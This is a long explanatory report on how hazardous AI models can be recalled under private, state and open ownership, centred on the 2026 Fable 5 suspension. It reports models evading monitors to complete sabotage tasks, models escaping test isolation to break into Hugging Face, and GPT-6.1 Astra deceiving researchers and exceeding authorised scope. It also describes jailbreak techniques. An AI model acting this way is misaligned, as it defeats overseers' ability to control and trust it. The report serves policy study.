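# Who Can Recall a Dangerous AI Model: Private, State and Open Ownership Compared

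## What it means to recall a model, and who holds the copies

Recalling an AI model means taking it out of use, or making it safer, after people have begun to rely on it and someone has found it dangerous. The danger may be a capability the developer had not noticed, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, or behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions. Manufacturers have recalled cars, medicines and toys for decades, but AI models have almost no such history. The news article *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that a government intervention first suspended general access to a model in June 2026, when a US export-control order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. How far a recall can succeed depends a great deal on where the copies of the model are and who controls them.

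### Weights, hosted models and downloaded models

For practical purposes, a trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. Training sets these numbers, at great expense. Running the model means using them to compute an answer to a user's request, so anyone who can alter the numbers can alter what the model does. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

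Running the file takes more hardware than storing it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, on one's own machines takes at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, or about $200,000 of hardware, if the model's numbers are stored at reduced precision. At the original precision, the processors cost about $300,000. Most private individuals can't afford that, though they can rent machines by the hour, but a company or a well-funded criminal group easily could. Smaller models need less hardware, and some reduced versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, run on a personal computer.

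Most people never handle a model's weights, because they use a hosted model. Their requests go to servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and only the answers come back. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for tying access to a model's capabilities, lists the ways a hosting developer can control later use: monitor usage, limit its rate, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a user or discontinue the model. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer loses all of these controls over that copy. The new holder can retrain it for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms and pass on the result without the developer's knowledge.

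For many downloaders that independence is the attraction. The benefits of local hosting that Solaiman and colleagues list include keeping the same version of the model and not depending on anyone outside. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, benefited from this in July 2026, after an AI agent broke into its systems. ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* recounts that the platform's staff first fed the attack data to hosted models, whose safeguards blocked the requests. They then got their analysis by running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on their own hardware. Z.ai could not have refused them, or stopped them if it had discovered a serious hazard in GLM-5.2 that week.

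Other arrangements fall between these two, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) mentions gated access and release to researchers only. For a recall, though, the important change comes as soon as the owner gives the weights to anyone else. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on testing whether outsiders can extract personal data from models, counts weights shared with a known partner among the releases that a provider cannot withdraw, just like weights published to the world. A contract can oblige the partner to delete its copy, but *The Closing Window* describes the verifiable deletion of weights as an unsolved problem, so the owner would have to trust the partner to have done it.

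### Why nobody sends a model back

When a manufacturer recalls a faulty pram, each pram returned is one fewer in use, and the manufacturer can count them. Returning a file of model weights does not take the model out of use, because the sender can keep a copy. Even a developer that wanted to delete its own model would have to find all the copies. *The Closing Window* points out that developers typically train a frontier model as many instances on different hardware and save numerous intermediate versions along the way. Serving the model to customers spreads it further, and *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights from theft, describes deployment across rented processors, shared data centres and sites in different regions.

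A model recall therefore has to close access to the model, delete or replace copies of it, or do both. If the model has a host, the host can close access quickly. Deleting or replacing copies requires each person who holds one to cooperate or be compelled to.

A model's capabilities can also spread without its weights leaking. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model. US security agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A model trained this way may or may not reproduce the original's hazard, but if it does, recalling the original will not affect the imitation.

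### Recall, withdrawal, patch and restriction

In the broad sense, recalling a model means withdrawing it or making it safer when it is already in use. Anthropic used the word in a similar sense in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), objecting to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people."

A withdrawal stops anyone from newly obtaining the model and, if the model is hosted, from using it. A patch removes or blocks the hazard while the model stays in use. The developer might retrain the model or add a safety classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers it classifies as harmful. A restriction limits who may use the model, for what, or how much, for instance by admitting only customers whose identity the host has verified.

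The same measure can have very different results depending on how people got the model. Withdrawing a hosted model ends its use, but withdrawing an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter, takes down the download page and leaves every earlier download working. Residual copies are those that people can still run in their hazardous form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that a host can roll out a patch to all its users at once, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that anyone will install it.

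The EU AI Act defines the terms more narrowly. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a withdrawal aims to keep an AI system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall applies to systems that deployers, the organisations and professionals who use them, already have. It aims to return the system to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. The Act's recall is therefore one form of recall in the broad sense, and it excludes a patch that leaves the system running. Switching off a hosted model would count as both a withdrawal and a recall, since it stops new supply and existing use. The 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus left both definitions unchanged, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*.

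These definitions fit AI models awkwardly. Article 3 applies them to AI systems, the finished products that people use, whereas the European Commission's *Article 93* page describes the Commission asking providers of general-purpose models to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model." The definitions do not settle whether recalling a model extends to every product that other companies have built on it. The Act also does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, so on a literal reading a recall need not reach a hobbyist with a downloaded copy. Both definitions depend on what a measure aims to do, so a provider could carry out a recall in the legal sense and leave thousands of copies running.

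### Owners and custodians

A private model belongs to a company, which decides who may use it and on what terms. A state model belongs to a public body, which runs it for its own purposes. Open ownership is a looser term, because someone usually still holds legal rights in an open-weight model and licenses it, but in practice control passes to everyone with a copy. Özcan and colleagues consider such licences hard to enforce, and cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

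The legal owner of a model is entitled to make decisions about it, but carrying them out depends on the custodian, meaning whoever physically controls a copy of the weights. The owner and custodian are often different parties, even for the most closely held commercial models.

Amazon Bedrock is a service through which customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) use models from various developers. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, states that Anthropic's staff have no access to the infrastructure that runs Claude there, and that Bedrock sets the access criteria for each Claude model. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS gives each developer's models a dedicated account that the developer cannot enter. This protects customers' data, but it also means that Anthropic cannot shut off Claude on Bedrock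 by itself. In the June 2026 suspension, Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* quotes AWS as saying that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. AWS was willing, but a less cooperative custodian, or one under another government's orders, could have delayed.

A customer of such a service has even less control. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) audits the position of an operator that builds on a model it does not own. The operator controls its own data and can log the model's inputs and outputs. But it does not have the weights and cannot see the model's internal workings or patch the model, while the vendor may change it at any time. If the operator discovers a hazard, it can stop using the model and report the problem to the vendor, but it cannot fix the model for itself or anyone else.

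A private company's model can also run on a government's network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model for national security research. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, a Vox article by Keating (2026) quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, reports that the weights arrived in locked metal briefcases with an armed escort. OpenAI presumably cannot switch off that copy remotely.

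Funding a model does not give a government control over its copies. The French government funded BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. Hugging Face coordinated the several hundred volunteer researchers and engineers who built it and released it in 2022 for anyone to download. A French minister who wanted BLOOM out of use today would be in much the same position as a company that had published its own model's weights.

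Some copies are held by people the owner never chose. On 24 February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA* relates that a week later a download link for the whole package appeared on the internet forum 4chan, and users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, where Meta, still the owner, filed takedown requests. Unauthorised use of a hosted model is a milder problem than a leaked copy because the host can close access. In April 2026 outsiders reportedly got into Anthropic's hosted Mythos model by guessing where it was located (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

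Special hardware might one day give owners more control over who holds copies of their models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes devices that keep weights under hardware-enforced protection, which could make theft harder and support verifiable commitments about where a model runs. An owner with such a device in a partner's data centre would have more reason to believe that no stray copy existed. The agenda cautions that secure custody is not a complete solution. *The Closing Window* adds a problem for any government relying on such hardware, which is that a developer could extract its own weights much more easily than an outsider could.

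### Four conditions for a recall

A recall can work only if someone knows of the hazard, has the authority to act, can reach the copies and is willing to accept the resulting losses.

Knowing that a model is dangerous depends partly on who can watch it in use. On Bedrock, AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 for up to 30 days so that automated systems can look for abuse, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Nobody has a comparable record for a model running on thousands of private machines. The authority to recall a model may come from ownership, a contract or a statute, but the ability to withdraw copies belongs to whoever holds them, and a party may reach most copies and miss the one that matters. Even a developer with the power to recall its main product may be unwilling to, because a recall loses revenue and disrupts customers, and the evidence for it may later turn out to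 be weak.

No single party has to meet all four conditions. In June 2026 the US government believed it knew of a hazard and had the authority to issue an order, Anthropic bore much of the cost, and AWS could reach copies that Anthropic could not. But each division of this kind adds a point at which one party must persuade or compel another. Where the divisions fall depends on the kind of ownership, and much about them is uncertain:

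| Condition | Private, hosted model | Model that a government runs | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the hazard | The developer and its cloud partners can monitor use. How much evidence is enough to act on? | The agency sees how the model behaves. Would the company that built it, or any outsider, find out? | Anyone can test the model, but nobody sees all of its use. Who gathers the findings? |
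| Authority to act | The developer can decide for itself. Which governments can force it, and under what law? | The agency and its superiors can decide. Can anyone outside overrule them? | The developer and the download sites control their own pages. Who has authority over people with copies? |
| Reach | The developer and each cloud partner reach the copies on their own servers. Are there others? | Whoever runs the machines reaches the copies on them. Do contractors or other agencies hold more? | Each holder reaches only their own copy. What can takedowns and patches still achieve? |
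| Willingness to bear the cost | The developer loses revenue and its customers lose a tool. What would make it act anyway? | The agency loses a tool that its work may depend on. Who would press it to stop? | Removing a download page is cheap, but holders would have to give up a working model. Why would they? |

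## Deciding that a deployed model must be recalled

Before anyone can recall a model, someone has to find the hazard, judge how serious it is and decide that a recall is worth the disruption. They often have to do this while the evidence is still limited. Who hosts the model affects both what people can find out and how much harm a mistake would do.

### How a hazard comes to light

The host of a model can watch people use it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it began monitoring all outside use in which the model works with tools for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against what the developer or user intended. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this monitoring takes significant computing power. It also reports that the model sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed when testers instructed it to evade its monitors, which is a reason not to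 rely completely on monitoring.

Privacy promises limit what a host can learn. Some business customers want zero data retention, which means the host does not keep their requests. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines zero retention with automated monitoring for misuse. This monitoring can catch misuse that the host already knows to look for. But if someone discovers a new jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, the host presumably can't search past requests to see who had already used it.

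Without such traffic to watch, the publisher of an open-weight model mostly has to wait for researchers, journalists or victims to get in touch.

Outside testers can examine any model they can access. Gray Swan, the security company behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, runs its own safety tests on new releases and publishes every result. But Gleave points out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that probing hosted models for harmful answers violates developers' usage policies, and that non-disclosure agreements can keep the findings from the public. Developers dispute the severity of findings even from FAR.AI, the non-profit Gleave leads, which tests models for many of them.

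Some developers have made reporting easier. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside groups that would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring.

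People can test an open-weight model on their own machines without an account that someone could close. In that respect, open models are easier to scrutinise than hosted ones, though they are harder to fix afterwards.

Governments also test models. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them, and Anthropic has promised government evaluators early access to its most capable models. Evaluators need this kind of cooperation to test hosted models, but they can download open-weight models themselves. A model on a government's classified network is the hardest for outsiders to examine. Staff at the agency using it may be the only people who can notice a problem, and they may not be free to tell the developer.

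Sometimes damage is the first sign of a hazard. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. In September, OpenAI disclosed six new safety incidents and began rolling out a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Incidents can reveal a hazard under any kind of ownership, but with an open-weight model, investigators may struggle to establish which model an attacker used.

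### Grading a jailbreak

When Amazon's report of a bypass in Fable 5 reached the US government in June 2026, the industry had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. On 30 June Anthropic proposed one, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already widely available, including weaker AI models.
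- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks the same technique works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack. A jailbreak that works on the first try scores high, and one that needs expert prompting and many retries scores low.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is already online scores high.

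A later, fuller draft, which SecurityBrief UK covered in early July, adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the calculated level, for instance if nobody can fix the problem soon, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and scoring stops.

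In one invented case, a student finds that a hosted model will point out a flaw in an old web program when asked for help with a short story. The trick is easy and thousands of people have shared it, but free scanning tools find the same flaw. The jailbreak adds no capability, so it is rated CJS-0 however popular it becomes.

In the second case, someone posts a paragraph on a public forum that, when pasted before almost any request, makes the model write working attacks on well-defended systems. Even specialists would struggle to match these attacks. The jailbreak works on the first try and against many kinds of software. It gets full marks on all four criteria, which puts it at CJS-4. If its finder had told only the developer, the discoverability score would have been zero and the total lower. The total would then jump once the text leaked, even though the model had not changed.

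The scale measures a jailbreak against other available tools, so the same jailbreak can score lower as those tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before then would have been serious, but today it would be rated CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. Similarly, once an open-weight model has a dangerous skill, a jailbreak that unlocks the same skill in a hosted model scores close to zero. This is a reasonable way to judge how much good one recall would do. But it also lets each developer cite the others' models as a reason to keep its own running, and the scale does not measure the harm those models do together.

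In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed the newest such scale. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

A jailbreak scale can't grade every reason for a recall, because a model may deceive its users or exceed its instructions without being jailbroken. Anthropic's draft also doesn't set a level at which a developer must withdraw a model. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to do devastating damage to power grids, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds similar gaps in the broader safety frameworks of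 five large developers, which sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide.

### Duties to report an incident

The EU and California already require developers to report serious incidents, and New York will from January 2027.

| Law | Who must report | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay". The voluntary Code of Practice sets limits of 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
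| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models, which the law defines by the computing power used in training | The state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, an appropriate authority such as the police | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if the risk is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | The state, which is setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |

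These reporting duties would miss many hazards that might justify a recall. The EU rules cover incidents that have led to serious harm, and most of California's categories also require actual harm. California also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. In either place, a developer would probably not have to report a newly found jailbreak that had harmed no one, whereas makers of ordinary products often have to report a dangerous defect before anyone gets hurt.

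A company's definition of severe risk may not match the law's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how OpenAI meets its legal obligations, says that the company's internal safety policy may define catastrophic risk differently.

Reporting deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, which favours developers who can't see their models in use. The EU and Californian duties cover both open-weight and hosted models, but a publisher doesn't have to report an incident it never hears about. The European rules largely don't apply to military models, because the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for defence or national security.

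### Weighing a recall against its cost

Suppose a developer has received a worrying report about its hosted model and needs two weeks to check it. It could suspend the model now or leave it running until the results are in. A simple rule is to act now if

p × r × H > C,

where p is the probability that the hazard is real, H is the harm the model would do in those two weeks if it is, r is the share of that harm a recall would prevent, and C is the expected cost of interrupting the service.

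All the numbers here are invented. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the hazard is real, and that a real hazard would do $500 million of harm in two weeks. The developer controls every copy, so r is 1, and the expected harm averted is $50 million. Suppose also that suspending the model costs the developer and its customers $2 million a day, or $28 million over the two weeks. The developer should then suspend the model even though the report is probably wrong, and should do so at any probability above 5.6%.

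Now suppose the recall can't be reversed, perhaps because customers would move permanently to a competitor, at a total cost of $400 million. If the hazard is real, the developer will have to withdraw the model anyway, so acting now costs only the two weeks of service, or $28 million. If the alarm is false, acting costs the full $400 million. The expected cost of acting now is 0.1 × $28 million plus 0.9 × $400 million, or about $363 million, so the developer should wait. It would need to be about 46% sure that the hazard is real before acting.

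The decision also depends on how much of the harm a recall can still prevent. For example, taking down the download page of an open-weight model might prevent only a fifth of the harm, because most of the people likely to misuse the model already have it.

| Case | Expected harm averted | Expected cost | At a 10% probability | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, reversible suspension | $50 million | $28 million | Suspend | 5.6% |
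| Hosted model, irreversible withdrawal | $50 million | $363 million | Wait | 46% |
| Open-weight model, a fifth of the harm preventable | $10 million | $28 million | Wait | 28% |

The last row probably overstates the cost, since people who already have the model can carry on using it. If removing the page costs only $3 million, the rule favours removing it, but $40 million of the expected $50 million of harm would remain. The publisher also has a reason to hurry that doesn't apply in the hosted cases. It can put the page back up if the alarm was false, but it can't take back copies that people download while it waits.

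The rule's weak point is that its inputs are hard to estimate. Nobody has a good way to tell whether a hazard that no one has seen before has a 10% chance of occurring, and a small chance of enormous harm can outweigh everything else in the calculation. A severity score helps estimate the harm (H) but does little to help estimate its probability (p). Interrupting the model's service may also cause harm, for example if hospitals or security teams lose a tool they rely on.

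Whoever decides also rarely bears all the losses. Suppose the developer of the hosted model would lose $20 million from the suspension, but expects to pay for only a tenth of the $50 million in harm the model is likely to do. It would compare $5 million with $20 million and leave the model running. A government that orders a suspension is biased toward suspending, since it loses none of the revenue. An agency running its own model could, like the company, favor leaving it running if suspending it would disrupt the agency's work and the harm would mostly fall on outsiders.

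### OpenAI stops GPT-6.1 Astra

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, after the model failed to follow instructions and tried to deceive the company's researchers in internal tests (summarised in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The New York Times reported that the model did not meet safety standards (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*).

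OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One tested whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced staying within authorised scope as one of GPT-6 Astra's improvements.

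OpenAI was judging its own model. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Most of the academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the cancellation, but Fazl Barez of Oxford argued that such choices need independent oversight. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's thought it odd that people were debating the matter at all, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI narrowly avoided a disaster or was being very careful.

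Stopping a model before release causes little disruption. No customer has built anything on it, no cloud partner has to switch it off, and the previous model is still available. The decision is also easy to reverse. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August over its cyber capabilities and released it less than a month later. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests the delay may have been a first for a frontier developer. OpenAI also had a new model soon after the September cancellation, as Gray Swan published test results for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a launch over safety concerns, but weaker evidence that it would withdraw a model that millions of people were already paying for.

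The developer of an open-weight model controls every copy only until the model is released. Analytics Insight reported that OpenAI once postponed an open-weight model a week before its planned launch to allow more safety testing, and that this was the second delay.

An unreleased model can still do harm, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Cancelling a launch keeps the model away from the public, but the developer still has the weights and can run them internally.

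## Withdrawing, patching or restricting a model its developer hosts

A developer that hosts its own model has many options short of switching it off. It can shut out one customer, slow the service down, block certain kinds of answer or restore an earlier version. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, drew up an early catalogue of these measures for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They left out models that anyone can download because they considered restrictions on those models largely unenforceable.

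Computer security distinguishes containment, which stops an incident from spreading, from remediation, which fixes its cause. If someone is using a model to design a pathogen, closing their account is containment. Changing the model so that it no longer helps anyone design one is remediation, which takes longer and needs testing because a repair can cause new faults.

### From blocking a user to switching off the model

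The mildest measure is to block a user by closing an account or refusing connections from certain internet addresses, which can take the host minutes once it knows whom to block. A few weeks before the June 2026 suspension, the US government asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly did so (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*).

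Blocking a user leaves the model as dangerous as before for everyone else. The blocked user may also return under another name, or reach the model through another company's product, where the host can't easily see who is using it. A host that doesn't know whom to block can instead admit only users on an approved list. If the host drew up the list beforehand, hospitals and power companies can keep a tool they rely on while everyone else loses access.

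A rate limit caps how much people can use the model, for instance by limiting prompts per hour. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises its hourly limit, and automated agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour can now run without a break. Some of them run a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company then restores the old limit for all but its safety-critical customers. Lowering the limit is quick and helps when the harm depends on volume, as with disinformation, but it does little when a single answer is enough to cause the harm.

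Output filters block individual answers, and some also check the requests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes several ways to build these filters. A developer can give an existing language model written instructions to act as a safety classifier, which is simple to set up but takes a lot of computing power to run on every request. Training a dedicated classifier takes longer, but each check then uses less computing power. A developer can also use a probe, a very small program that reads the model's internal activity. Probes need little computing power and are often quick to retrain, though they may miss unfamiliar cases.

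All of these filters block access to the model's dangerous ability without removing it. Attackers can sometimes get around them by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking steps or spreading it across several accounts. A stricter filter usually also blocks more harmless requests.

The host can also limit how people use the model. It can ban high-stakes applications in its terms of use, which requires no engineering but works only if the host can find out what its customers are doing. Or it can stop the model from browsing the web, operating other software or setting its own sub-goals. These technical limits apply to every user at once, and they break any product that relies on a disabled function.

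A developer can retrain a model to try to remove the hazard itself, but current methods often fail. According to the Frontier Model Forum, safety training changes a model's surface behaviour without altering its underlying capabilities, and a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo it. A small amount of further training may also reverse targeted unlearning, which is meant to erase specific knowledge. Users of a hosted model can't retrain it unless the host lets them, so an imperfect patch is safer there than on a downloaded model. But a jailbreak may still bring out what the training suppressed.

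A rollback replaces the current version of a model with an earlier one. It can be fast because the earlier version already exists and the developer knows how it behaves. It removes a hazard introduced by the latest update, but not one that the earlier version shares. If the developer can't tell whether earlier versions share the hazard, O'Brien and colleagues suggest withdrawing them too.

A full shutdown ends everyone's use of the model through the host. The developer can do this by taking the model off the market, cutting power to the machines that run it or destroying the weights. Only destroying every copy of the weights removes the hazard permanently, but a developer that hopes to repair the model has reason to keep a copy.

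Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model that made things up, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model that many products depend on.

They recommend that contracts state that the developer may restrict the model in an emergency, and that guarantees of uninterrupted service make an exception for this. Customers in critical fields should have a fallback ready, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Someone on duty also needs the authority to act. In another of their scenarios, the chief executive is asleep when a model begins hijacking other users' requests, and the leader of the night security team shuts it down.

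Developers have since adopted parts of this approach. The Frontier Model Forum's report on methods its member companies use or are researching includes blocking answers, ending a user's session, sending cases to human reviewers and, in severe cases, contacting the police. The company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) set conditions for halting deployment if safeguards prove insufficient. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers critical safety incidents from detection to outside reporting. A bill in the US Congress would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

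### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both are the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work and made Fable 5 available to the public with many more safeguards.

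In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards. It set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past the classifiers would still not reach anything dangerous. The company warned at launch that some jailbreaks would succeed anyway. A source close to Anthropic said the company had notified the government of the release several times and that the government did not object, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

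Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and its cloud partner, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found prompts that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did, adding that the cyber capabilities of every frontier model worried him. At least five other companies had contacted senior officials by Friday morning.

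The two sides describe Friday differently. Axios' Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which it did not explain. Officials told reporters that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. In a post quoted by the Miami Herald, White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked chief executive Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or remove the model, and that "Dario refused".

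At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls. The company needed the government's approval before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties.

The order was formally a restriction, since Americans could still use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Amodei realised that the order would in effect take the models offline and called Lutnick that night. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

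Anthropic also needed its cloud partners to act. AWS (2026) had launched Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS but has no access to the machines behind Bedrock. At 9:26 p.m., about four hours after the letter, AWS posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access, according to the log in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). In the notice, which IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces, AWS told customers that other models, including Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8, would keep running. Fable 5's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

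The shutdown therefore took less than five hours from the letter's arrival, even with a second company involved. But conditions were favourable because the model had been on sale for only three days, an older one could replace it, and AWS cooperated.

### How serious was the flaw?

Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was minor. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company later tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code for exploiting one of them. The jailbreak would therefore score low for capability gain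 under Anthropic's proposed severity criteria.

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions people defending a system normally ask, and that AI models need to answer them. Other cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same issue.

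Government officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. The administration had the National Security Agency (NSA) review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient, according to Digital Today. One official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none had reached Mythos's level. Semafor reported that some in the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that it was unclear what evidence supported this, and that Anthropic said officials had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with it.

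The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of what Amazon's researchers got out of the model. Anthropic ran the comparison and chose the outside expert, but it named the models it had tested, so others with access to the report could check the result. The government seems to have had a broader concern that if a fairly simple prompt could get past the safeguards once, another might draw out skills that no other public model had. Showing that Haiku could do the same task doesn't address that concern.

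Anthropic argues that the technique got into the safety margin but not past it, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. That defence is reasonable, but it depends on how well the margin would hold against attackers with more time than Amazon's researchers had. The government did not make its case easy to assess either. Anthropic said that, as of the day of the shutdown, it had received only verbal evidence.

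### The new classifier and the return

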